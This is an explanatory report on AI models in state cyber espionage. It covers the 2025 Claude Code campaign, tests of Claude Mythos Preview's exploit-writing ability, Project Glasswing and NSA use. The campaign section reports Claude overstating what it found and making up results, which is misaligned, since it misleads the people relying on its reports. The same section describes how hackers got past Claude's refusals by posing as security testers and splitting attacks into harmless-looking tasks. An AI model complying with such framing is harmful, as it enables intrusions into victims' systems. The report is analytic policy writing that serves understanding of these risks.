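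Some of the disclosed flaws must have been in somebody's stockpile. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found 271 flaws in Firefox, which the browser's makers then fixed. If an agency had an exploit for one of them, it lost the exploit when the flaw was fixed, without anyone outside the agency knowing that the exploit existed. Ofonagoro reports an argument by the cryptographer Matthew Green that if software companies constantly search their own code with AI, there may be too few flaws left for the market in hacking tools to supply its customers.

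Schneier on Security (2026) also expects the number of newly found flaws to rise and then fall as the models run out of flaws to find, but doesn't say when. Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, said in September 2026 that AI was exposing long-standing problems rather than creating new ones (Starks, 2026, *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*). That fits with a limited backlog of old mistakes. But programmers, and now models, write new code every day, and much old equipment never gets updates. The supply of usable flaws could shrink a lot for browsers and phones while hardly changing for the controllers in a water plant.

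Agencies may benefit in the meantime, because finding flaws has become faster than fixing them. In April 2026 alone, Mythos found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, according to a ProPublica investigation republished by Techdirt (2026). A manager said engineers were in "a mad dash" to catch up. An agency that can find the same bugs can use them until a patch is released, and for longer against targets that are slow to install it. WannaCry, for example, spread through a flaw that had been public for two months. More organizations may delay installing patches after a week in November when outages, possibly caused by rushed patches, hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the NSA and others.

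Those 231 SharePoint bugs are nearly six times as many as the 39 flaws that the US government disclosed in all of 2023, though the two numbers aren't strictly comparable because many of the bugs would never make a good exploit. The government's review board, which gives ten bodies five days to consider each flaw, can't handle hundreds a month. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that the surge in flaws found by AI requires changes to the review process. A higher rediscovery rate also strengthens the case for disclosure under the existing criteria, because the agency can expect fewer months of exclusive use from each flaw, while Americans who use the software are exposed to more attackers.

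All this makes stored exploits less valuable and the ability to produce new ones more valuable. An agency now needs a steady supply of new exploits, which a capable model can provide. The agency can get that supply as an ordinary customer, at degree 1, if the company lets it use the model for hacking. It has a reason to want more control only if it also wants to stop others from finding the same flaws.

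### Is a model like an exploit?

After WannaCry, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leaks of government exploits to a theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. If an exploit is a weapon, it seems natural to call a model that writes exploits a weapon too, and to store it like one. The two differ in most of the ways that matter for custody:

| | Secret exploit | Frontier model |
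|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Loses much of its value once the software's maker learns of the flaw | Stays valuable when everyone knows that it exists |
| Maker | An agency, or a contractor that sells to governments | A company that sells to the public |
| Generality | Works on some versions of one product | Works on many kinds of software, and does office work too |
| Upkeep | Needs repair when the target's software changes | Needs a data center, and better models overtake it within months |
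| Use to defenders | Lets them fix one flaw, if they learn of it | Keeps finding flaws for them to fix |

The weapon analogy works best for theft, although missiles are a poor example because an army notices when one is missing and a thief can fire it only once. A thief can copy an exploit or a model's weights without removing the original, as Williams did with exploits, and sell the copy to any number of buyers. An agency could reasonably want the weights of a strong hacking model to be at least as secure as its exploits.

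A stolen model would be worse than a stolen exploit in one respect, because no single patch could protect against it. After EternalBlue was stolen, Microsoft patched the flaw it used, and every computer that installed the patch was safe from that exploit. With a stolen model, defenders would have to fix the flaws it could find one by one, and hope to find them before the thief did. The thief would need a good deal of computing power to run the model, which rules out most criminals but not a large state.

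The analogy is weaker on secrecy. The NSA kept EternalBlue hidden because Microsoft would have destroyed its value by fixing the flaw. Nobody can do that to a model, so an agency could keep using one without hiding it. The agency would need to hide only what it does with the model, and it could do that by running a private copy on its own network while the company kept selling to everyone else. Without the need to hide the model itself, the remaining reason for an agency to take custody of it is to keep it from enemies.

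Custody would also be much more disruptive for AI models than for exploits, because different organizations make them. When the NSA writes an exploit itself, nobody loses a product if the agency locks it away, and when it buys one from a contractor like Trenchant, governments are the only intended customers. Seizing an AI company's best model would also take it away from ordinary customers, and the agency would have to seize another every few months to keep up with newer models.

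The analogy fails most clearly on defense. By keeping EternalBlue secret, the NSA denied Microsoft one repair. An agency that had taken sole custody of Mythos before anyone else could use it would have denied Firefox's makers 271 repairs and Microsoft many more. The agency could have run the model itself and passed on the flaws it found. The US government now has a clearinghouse for flaws, called Gold Eagle, although experts consider its promises overblown, according to *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026). China requires companies to report the flaws they find. However it learned of flaws, an agency that also spies would have to decide whether to pass each one on for repair or keep it for its own use.

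## The Chinese state campaign run with Claude Code in 2025

In 2025, hackers who Anthropic believes worked for the Chinese state used Claude Code, a product in which the company's Claude models write and run programs, to attack about 30 companies and government agencies. They got a capable hacking tool more easily than the criminals and foreign spies who used EternalBlue, which somebody first had to take from the NSA. The hackers used Anthropic's own service and didn't have the model's weights, so they were only at degree 1 on the scale of control, and Anthropic could read what they typed and cut them off. Forecasters had mostly expected China to steal the weights of an American model.

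### How the campaign worked

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002. Its members chose the targets, which included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. They had built software that split each attack into small jobs and gave them to many copies of Claude at once. Claude's training makes it refuse to attack people's computers, so the hackers told Claude they worked for a legitimate security firm and were testing defenses. Security firms routinely run such tests, and each job looked harmless on its own.

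Claude surveyed the targets' networks, looked for weak points, wrote exploit code and tried the passwords it found. Once inside, it sorted stolen data by intelligence value and kept notes that let other operators take over. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, with government agencies and major technology companies among the victims. If a handful means about five, the hackers got into about one target in six.

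Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. A person still had to approve the step from looking for weaknesses to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords to get into more systems, and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic said in its shorter announcement that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign.

Anthropic describes the 80 to 90% sometimes as a share of tactical operations and sometimes as a share of the whole campaign, so it isn't clear what the figure measures. It also gave times for two examples. In the first, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and giving approval. In the second, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes on their part. The person's share of the time in these examples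 was about 1% to 14%, not counting the time spent choosing the targets and building the software.

The decisions reserved for people are more informative than the percentage. An intelligence service would probably want a person to approve each break-in even if the model were flawless, because breaking into the wrong ministry can cause a diplomatic crisis.

Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a secret discovery. The hackers had to check its results, which used up some of the time they had saved. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

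Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025, after the attack had gone on long enough to trigger its detection systems, though it didn't say how long that took. Over the next ten days it worked out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organizations and shared information with authorities it didn't name.

### Doubts about the evidence

Many security researchers were unimpressed. Reports on break-ins usually include indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses or malicious files that other organizations can search for on their own systems. Anthropic published none, and the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* listed them first among the missing details. BleepingComputer, a security news site, asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer.

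Without such evidence, only the victims and the authorities could check the story. The link to China also rests mainly on Anthropic's word. The company said it had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group, but didn't publish its reasons. MITRE, which runs ATT&CK, a widely used catalog of hacking methods and campaigns, more cautiously describes the group as having a "likely China nexus".

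Others doubted that the attack was as autonomous or as new as Anthropic made it sound. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported some of these objections. The security researcher Daniel Card called the report "marketing guff", though he agreed that AI is a "super boost". A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated it "90% Flex 10% Value". A critic quoted by BleepingComputer expected no practical effect on defenders, because the hackers had used open-source tools that existing defenses would probably detect.

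Anthropic's announcement at first greatly overstated the pace of the hackers' requests, which did not help the company's case. It said they made thousands of requests per second. The next day the company corrected this to thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second. That is still faster than anyone can type, so it shows that software was operating Claude. But Anthropic had based its estimate of Claude's share of the work partly on the pace of requests, and a fast pace is weak evidence of how much judgment Claude exercised.

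Anthropic also sells AI to defenders, and in its report it advises them to use more of it. But it also admits that its own product helped break into government agencies, which may not help it win customers.

Anthropic didn't claim that the hacking techniques were new, and said the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. It considered the saving in labor new. Jacob Klein, who led its threat intelligence team, suggested that one person with the group's software could do the work of about ten, according to Lawfare. Lawfare also argued that the errors matter little to attackers who aren't after anyone in particular, since they can move on to the next victim. The errors matter more to a spy who has to get into a specific ministry and can't switch targets.

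Anthropic's next big report on misuse, in September 2026, did include indicators of compromise. It also contained snippets of malicious code and prompts, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. The critics were right that the 2025 report gave defenders little they could use. Their doubts about novelty look weaker now that other companies have described similar attacks.

### State misuse in 2026

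In much of the state-linked misuse that AI companies report, a model is still helping a person with a task. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February, found that hackers were using AI to research targets, deceive people and write malicious software faster. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a covert influence campaign that the company calls China's "Cyber Special Operations".

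OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes fake accounts that posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticized the United States. The people behind the accounts used ChatGPT to write posts and code to log in automatically, and to polish reports on their own work. Using a model this way saves time, but a person reads each answer and decides what to do with it.

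In other cases the model carries out much of the operation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic's findings fit public reports that link the group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments say belongs to Russia's foreign intelligence service. AI agents monitored whether security products could detect the group's malware and, when they could, rewrote the malware until it went undetected. The group stole email from at least eight organizations and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority. Claude ran large parts of the operation, but a person made each targeting decision.

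The same report describes a Chinese-speaking group, probably in Changsha, that targeted about 50 organizations. Two of its members were undergraduates. Its AI agents looked for flaws in security products and network equipment, and kept working while the members were away. One of these searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, although some may have been useless. The private group in RAND's study developed about that many exploits in a year.

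Another 13 agents collected public military and government documents on a schedule. Anthropic calls this espionage and notes that the collection matched the interests of state intelligence, but doesn't say that the students worked for the state.

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group also identified, for the first time, hackers with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. The hackers were criminals planning a mass attack, which Google may have prevented by finding the exploit first.

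By November, Russian-speaking hackers had used a system called exploit_agent to run what Google considers the first fully automated AI attack (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The hackers' language doesn't show that they worked for the Russian state. "Fully automated" may be too strong, because Google's current threat level, Stage 5, still involves at least one human operator (The Hill, 2026, *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'*).

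Otto also reports that these automated tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave a lot of traces. That may not matter to a criminal who wants money by the end of the day, but state groups that want to read a ministry's email for years have a reason to keep people in charge of their most delicate work.

Chinese and North Korean groups use AI to analyze stolen information, pose as recruiters and spread through networks, according to *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

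Google and Anthropic both think AI is helping weaker attackers catch up with states. Townsend (2026) reports Google's warning under the headline *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*. According to CyberScoop's summary, Anthropic's September report says AI has removed the skill advantage that state hackers had over lone criminals.

If that is right, it weakens the claim that a good hacking model gives a state a decisive military advantage, at least when the model is available to everyone. But Anthropic sees only hackers who use Claude. The best state hackers have good reason to keep their most secret work off an American company's computers, and they may still be well ahead.

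### How governments responded

In response to the 2025 campaign, the House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. Logan Graham, who led the team that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, appeared at a hearing in December 2025, but the hearing gave no agency any power over Claude.

Security agencies often respond to foreign hacking campaigns with advisories, public warnings that tell organizations what to look for. In this case Anthropic held much of the necessary information and hadn't published any indicators of compromise, so an agency that wanted to include them would have needed to get them from the company or the victims. MITRE's catalog entry describes the hackers' behavior in general terms, which helps defenders somewhat, but much less than a list of addresses to block would.

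In 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over a break-in at the startup Hugging Face, The Hill reports. That case concerned OpenAI's own models acting without permission, so it doesn't establish what a company owes victims when a customer is a foreign spy.

The authorities that Anthropic contacted learned of the Chinese campaign before the public did. This resembles degree 3, in which an agency sees significant findings first, except that Anthropic shared the information by choice and also told the victims. Anthropic kept the model and the records of what the hackers had typed, and it decided whom to ban and when to publish.

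### From misuse to control

A government could conclude from this that it should take custody of the models. It could also conclude that companies should monitor their customers better, or find out who they are before giving them access. The choice between these responses depends partly on who can see the misuse.

Anthropic had the best view of the 2025 campaign while it was happening, because it could see work directed at all 30 targets, while each victim could see only the attack on itself. An intelligence agency might have known from its own spying who the hackers were and what they had orders to find, which Anthropic could only infer. But the agency would have needed Anthropic's help to read the hackers' conversations with Claude.

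Each company sees only part of a hacking campaign, though. In July 2026, Microsoft described how the Russian group attacked hotel guests, two months before Anthropic published its account of how the group used Claude. Combining what each company knows requires companies and agencies to share information, which they can do without an agency controlling the model.

Monitoring by the company would be enough if it could stop attacks before they did much harm. In 2025 Anthropic stopped the campaign only after several break-ins. Some attackers in its 2026 report needed about three hours to go from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems, so a ten-day investigation would be much too slow. The company would have to block suspicious work automatically, which would sometimes lock out honest security testers.

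Outsiders also can't tell how much misuse a company misses. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but that count excludes the hackers it didn't notice.

Customer checks address the lie that worked in 2025, because a real security tester has a client who can confirm the job and the members of GTG-1002 presumably didn't. Checks would be enough only if attackers couldn't fake an identity or borrow someone else's. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, yet the group in Changsha was using it. A state can also set up a front company with real offices and employees.

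Stolen access is an even bigger problem. One hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on keys stolen from paying customers, who would have passed any check. SecurityBrief US described intruders who broke into an organization's cloud account and turned on AI services for their own use. Checks would therefore have to continue after a customer signs up, which would make them a form of monitoring.

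Under state custody, the hackers would have had no Claude service to use. But custody makes sense as a response only if three things are true. First, the hackers must have no good substitute, which is doubtful as long as other companies sell similar models and anyone can download Chinese open-weight ones. Second, the agency must be able to keep the model from being stolen. Third, the harm custody prevents must outweigh the loss to everyone else, including defenders. Anthropic's own investigators, for example, used Claude extensively to analyze the campaign.

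Custody is harder to justify because the hackers used widely sold models. Every hacking case in Anthropic's 2026 report involved its Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. The company found no such misuse of its more capable Fable and Mythos models, perhaps because it had put stronger safeguards on them. To prevent the reported attacks, an agency would have had to restrict access to products that many businesses rely on.

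An agency could make a better case for restricting only the most capable models, such as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back because of its hacking ability. That case would depend on what attackers could do with such a model, since the misuse recorded so far involved weaker ones.

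## Claude Mythos Preview: a model held back for its hacking ability

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave access only to organizations it had picked, which were supposed to use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic had discussed the model's hacking ability with US officials, but it presented the restrictions as its own decision. Forecasters had mostly expected a government to impose such restrictions.

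### Why Anthropic restricted the model

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software. In June, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic added about 150 organizations to the original 50 or so. The new organizations were based in more than 15 countries, and some worked in power, water and healthcare.

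Anthropic argued mainly that if defenders got the model first, they could fix many of the flaws before attackers had the means to find them. It expected other developers to have models this good at hacking within 6 to 12 months, and some of them might release theirs without safeguards. Anthropic also had no safeguard that would reliably stop attackers without hindering defenders, and in June it wrote that, as far as it knew, no other developer had one either.

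Anthropic worried more about the model's skill at writing exploits than about its skill at finding flaws. Breaking into a modern browser or operating system usually takes several steps, because an attacker has to defeat each layer of protection separately. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Mythos Preview could do the individual steps and combine them into a complete attack, and calls this one of the main reasons for the limited release.

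Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic hadn't set out to build a hacking tool. The AI 2027 scenario had predicted much the same for its fictional company. Hacking ability that arises this way is harder for an intelligence agency to control, because there is no weapons program to watch for, and any company that makes its models better at programming may end up with one that is good at hacking.

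### Anthropic's own tests

Carlini and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, put a program and its source code in an isolated environment with no internet connection and told Mythos Preview, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a mistake might be and ran the program to check. If it found something, it wrote a report with a demonstration. The researchers gave each copy of the model a different file so that hundreds of copies wouldn't all find the same bug, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain a bug. A final copy then judged whether each reported bug was real and important.

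One of the flaws had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Computers number the data they send over the internet, and the receiver confirms which numbers have arrived. OpenBSD keeps a list of gaps, which are ranges of sent data that the receiver hasn't confirmed. When a confirmation arrived, OpenBSD checked that the end of the confirmed range was valid, but not the start. It also compared two numbers by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign of the result, which works only if they are less than 2³¹ apart. An attacker could send a start number about 2³¹ away from the real ones, and OpenBSD would treat it as coming both before the gap and after everything confirmed so far. It would then delete the only gap on its list, try to attach a new one to the deleted entry, and crash.

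Anthropic ran the model on OpenBSD a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total and got several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

A spy would have limited use for this flaw, since it lets an attacker crash a machine but not read anything on it. A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video, would also be of limited use, since Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to exploit. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the mistake. An agency would be more interested in the exploit that the model wrote, without human help, for FreeBSD, another operating system. It gives an attacker full control of a file server without a password. EternalBlue gave the NSA that kind of access to Windows.

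Two experiments compared Mythos Preview with earlier models. The first started from flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. Firefox's makers had already fixed the flaws, so Carlini and colleagues asked the models to turn them into working exploits against the old version. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. In 29 more attempts, Mythos Preview got partway, gaining control over some of the values in the processor. These exploits worked on the engine alone, so a real attacker would still have had to escape the sandbox that separates web pages from the rest of the computer. In another case, Mythos Preview also escaped the sandbox, by chaining four flaws together.

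In the second experiment, the researchers ran each model once at each of roughly 7,000 points where data enters the programs in about a thousand open-source projects. They graded the worst crash a model could cause from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, full control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, each reached tier 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in tiers 1 and 2 and a handful in tiers 3 and 4, and it reached tier 5 on ten fully patched targets.

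Even a success rate of about 0.14%, or ten in 7,000 tries, would be plenty for an intelligence agency, because failed tries use only computing time and each success may be a new zero-day.

Anthropic had an interest in impressive results, and it chose which ones to show. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) mainly criticizes the company for not disclosing how often the model raises false alarms. Contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them, but those reports had already passed a filter. Other researchers have found that similar models that catch nearly every real bug also report convincing bugs in code that is fine. If Mythos Preview did this often, skilled people would still have to sort its output.

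Carlini and colleagues partly answer this objection. They looked mainly for memory errors, where a program reads or writes in the wrong place, which a standard tool can confirm automatically. They hadn't yet seen a false positive in FFmpeg. The objection still holds for many other kinds of mistake, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person, because no such tool exists for them.

### The British tests

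The UK AI Security Institute doesn't sell the model, which makes its results more convincing than Anthropic's. It began with capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. No model could do the expert-level tasks before April 2025. Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

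Each of these tasks tests a narrow skill, but a real attacker has to move from one machine to the next while keeping track of the goal. The institute therefore built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". A complete attack takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, and the institute estimates that people would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

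Ten attempts is a small sample, and a model with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65% could plausibly have succeeded three times. The average number of steps is probably a better guide to how far ahead the model was, because it also uses information from the failed attempts.

The network was also easier to attack than many real ones. It had no security staff trying to stop the intruder and lacked common defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute gave the model access to the network at the start, so it didn't have to break in. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once it had access, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

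That is a serious gap for an intelligence agency. Its targets are often well defended, and it usually needs to go unnoticed for months, which the test didn't measure. A criminal who wants to extort a small business would learn more from the results. The institute's other simulation, "Cooling Tower", covers industrial control systems. The model failed it because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

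The institute tested a newer version about a month later. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that it finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. The rise on "The Last Ones" could be luck. Romeo Dean had forecast a five-hour "hacking horizon" for the end of 2026, which is 25 person-hours for his team of five. If the institute's 20 hours are one person's work, the newer version was near that level by May, though one undefended network is weak evidence for a general trend.

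### Other evidence, and later models

In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, the research group Epoch AI compared models on about fifteen hacking benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits. Epoch AI assumed the same was true of its successor, Mythos 5. Exploit writing was also the ability that Anthropic said worried it most.

Anthropic's lead didn't last long. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber also fully took over "The Last Ones" in its best attempt, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, which covered the May results. In June, more than 100 security experts and executives wrote to the Trump administration that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Many signatories said they regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for security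 work. The signatories were asking the government to lift restrictions on Anthropic's models, so they had a reason to play down the difference.

These tests are too easy to rank the models of late 2026. The institute had already warned in April that networks without defenses would become too easy to distinguish the best models, and it was building new ones with active monitoring and staff who respond to attacks. By October, Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 to security teams. Evidence from the second half of the year comes largely from flaws in real software, such as the critical one in PHP that several groups found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

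### Thousands of flaws waiting for a fix

By May 22, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The company wrote that progress in security used to depend on finding flaws, but now depended on how fast people could check, report and fix them.

Open-source projects were slow to fix the flaws. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) relays the company's count for the same day. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects and knew of fixes for 97 of them (about 6%). Some of the reports were presumably only days old, so the share would have risen later. Anthropic also hadn't yet reported many other flaws, because it had people check the reports first to avoid overwhelming maintainers.

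This left Anthropic with a stockpile of zero-days. When it announced the model, software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found, and the company said it had thousands of serious ones. That was far more than the private group in RAND's study had collected, although many of Anthropic's flaws would never have become working exploits. Even so, a spy who stole the list could have used a weaker model than Mythos to exploit the flaws.

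Anthropic was collecting flaws to get them fixed, unlike an intelligence agency. It promised to publish the details of certain flaws within 135 days of reporting each one to the software's maker. It also published a hash of each document describing these flaws so that outsiders could later check that it had them. A hash is a short code that anyone can recompute once the document is published to confirm that it hasn't changed. The US government's review board has no such deadline for the flaws it keeps, and it publishes no hashes.

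### What Senator Warner said

At a hearing on June 11, 2026, Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the head of the NSA and Cyber Command had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems ...".

That officer, General Rudd, wasn't there. The Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists four witnesses, who came from a trade association, two think tanks and the research institute AI Now. The committee's page has no transcript, but Virtual Uncle's newsletter piece *The NSA Didn’t Say Mythos Hacked America* quotes the remark at greater length. In that version, Warner says "thank God it was Anthropic" and argues that voluntary testing won't be enough when a company has a less ethical chief executive. He was retelling a private conversation to argue for mandatory tests.

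Within days, people on social media falsely claimed that the NSA had announced that an AI had breached its systems. On June 23, an unnamed US official gave a more modest account in the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested the model together under Project Glasswing. It had found certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, but the official said this didn't mean it had exploited them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment.

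Warner said that the model broke in, whereas the official confirmed only that it found weaknesses. This is the most important difference between the two accounts, because finding a weakness isn't the same as exploiting it, especially if the system can detect intruders. The official may have been playing the result down, and the NSA would have good reason to want that.

It isn't certain which machines the agencies tested. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) reports that the agencies ran Mythos against their own classified environments. Virtual Uncle thinks they used replicas, but this appears to be a guess. Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, whose article made the quotation famous, later warned against taking the quotation literally. He thought the result must have depended on "using Mythos alongside other tools under very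 particular conditions", as quoted in Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*.

One of those conditions was probably a starting point inside the network. Agencies generally keep classified systems off the public internet, so an outside attacker would have to get in before using any of the flaws. If Mythos started inside, the exercise resembled the British one, in which the model also began with access. The test would then show that the systems were weak against an attacker already inside, which many security specialists would have believed without it.

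The model's part in the break-ins can't be judged without knowing how many systems the agencies tested, what they counted as breaking in, how much people helped, and how a good human team would have done in the same few hours, and none of that is public. The official's version is credible because it fits what Anthropic and the British institute found elsewhere. Warner's version would go well beyond their evidence, since the British institute couldn't say whether the model could beat active defenders.

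Even the modest version would give the NSA two reasons to want more control of the model: to keep it from anyone who might use it to hack American systems, and to hack other countries' systems with it.

### Anthropic as custodian

Project Glasswing only partly fits the six-degree scale, because the scale measures what an agency gets, and here the company held the degree 4 power to choose users. The agencies were at degrees 1 and 2, as users and testers. The NSA, for example, had permission to use Mythos on its classified networks.

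Anthropic chose the users by how much damage an attack on them could do. It estimated that for most partners in the June group, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many were vendors whose code large numbers of other organizations rely on. Before getting access, each new partner also had to meet security requirements that Anthropic didn't publish.

Neither of Anthropic's two announcements describes how the company protected Mythos Preview's weights. This is a large omission, given how many security specialists expect a state to steal a leading model. Partners could use the model through Anthropic's own service or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so they didn't need a copy. But the cloud companies presumably ran the model in their own data centers, which would have given a thief more places to try to steal the weights.

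There is a good case for leaving a model like this with its developer. Anthropic could give it to the makers of browsers and operating systems immediately, without waiting for a law or a committee. Unlike a spy agency, it had no reason of its own to leave their software insecure. Since the partners used the model through online services, Anthropic could presumably end any partner's access.

But a private firm was then rationing something that governments regard as strategic, and those it left out had no right of appeal. JPMorganChase had access, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported two weeks after the launch that CISA, the civilian agency that helps protect American banks and power plants, did not. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do, and it isn't clear why the agency lacked access. The administration was in a dispute with the company at the time, so Anthropic may not have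 been responsible. By late June CISA was among the agencies testing the model, according to The Next Web.

The selection of partners also had commercial effects. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, were launch partners, while their competitors outside the program had no access to the model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were partners and also sold access to it. Anthropic wasn't necessarily favoring anyone, since these companies run a large share of the world's software. But a public body that gave companies the same advantage would normally have to publish its selection rules and defend its choices.

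The program was also tiny compared with the need. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best hacking models for defense. Two hundred partners would be at most about one in a thousand of them, although fixes to widely used software also protect people who never use the model.

Warner's objection is harder to answer, because it would apply even if Anthropic had made every choice well. Anthropic was not obliged to hold the model back, and the next company to build one like it might release it. The government could overrule Anthropic when it wanted to, and in June it used export controls to make the company withdraw Mythos 5 from all its customers.

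Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be better suited to run large security projects like this one. In October it opened an expanded program that offers security professionals three levels of access to its most capable models, with fewer automatic blocks than other customers face. Professionals must apply, and Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

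## The NSA and Cyber Command as users of commercial models

Anthropic approved the NSA as a user of Claude Mythos Preview, just as it approved banks and browser makers. This was awkward because the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, had declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" shortly before the model came out and was trying to remove the company's products from the military. The agency was also used to owning its exploits, but now it relied on a vendor, and within three months parts of it had lost access to the newest version of the model.

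### How the NSA used Mythos

Axios revealed the arrangement in April 2026, citing two sources. Anthropic hadn't named the NSA as a user. One source said others in the Defense Department were also using the model, while the department was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security. The White House was also negotiating to use Mythos elsewhere in the government, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

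*Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026) says that the NSA first used Mythos on its own systems and then began testing Microsoft's systems. Microsoft also has Mythos, so it may soon find a flaw that the NSA has discovered in those systems and kept secret.

In June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. The engineers were helping its staff use the model and customize it for "specialized applications", according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. The newspaper's sources expected Mythos to be useful for getting into the networks of countries such as China and Iran, but didn't know whether the engineers were helping with any operation under way.

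To "customize" the model, the engineers may have written instructions for it and connected it to the agency's own software, leaving Anthropic's product unchanged. Or they may have trained it further on the agency's material, producing a version that no other customer has. Further training would bring the NSA closer to owning a tool of its own, but which they did is unclear from the public accounts.

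Published accounts don't settle whether Mythos has broken into a foreign network. The fullest is a New York Times article from August, which The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). Officials said the NSA could use Mythos on an "experimental" basis. The agency was using it to test the US military's defenses and look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Other tests were supposed to show how well the model could hack highly protected foreign networks. A senior official who had recently left the government said that ending this work would have been "unilateral disarmament".

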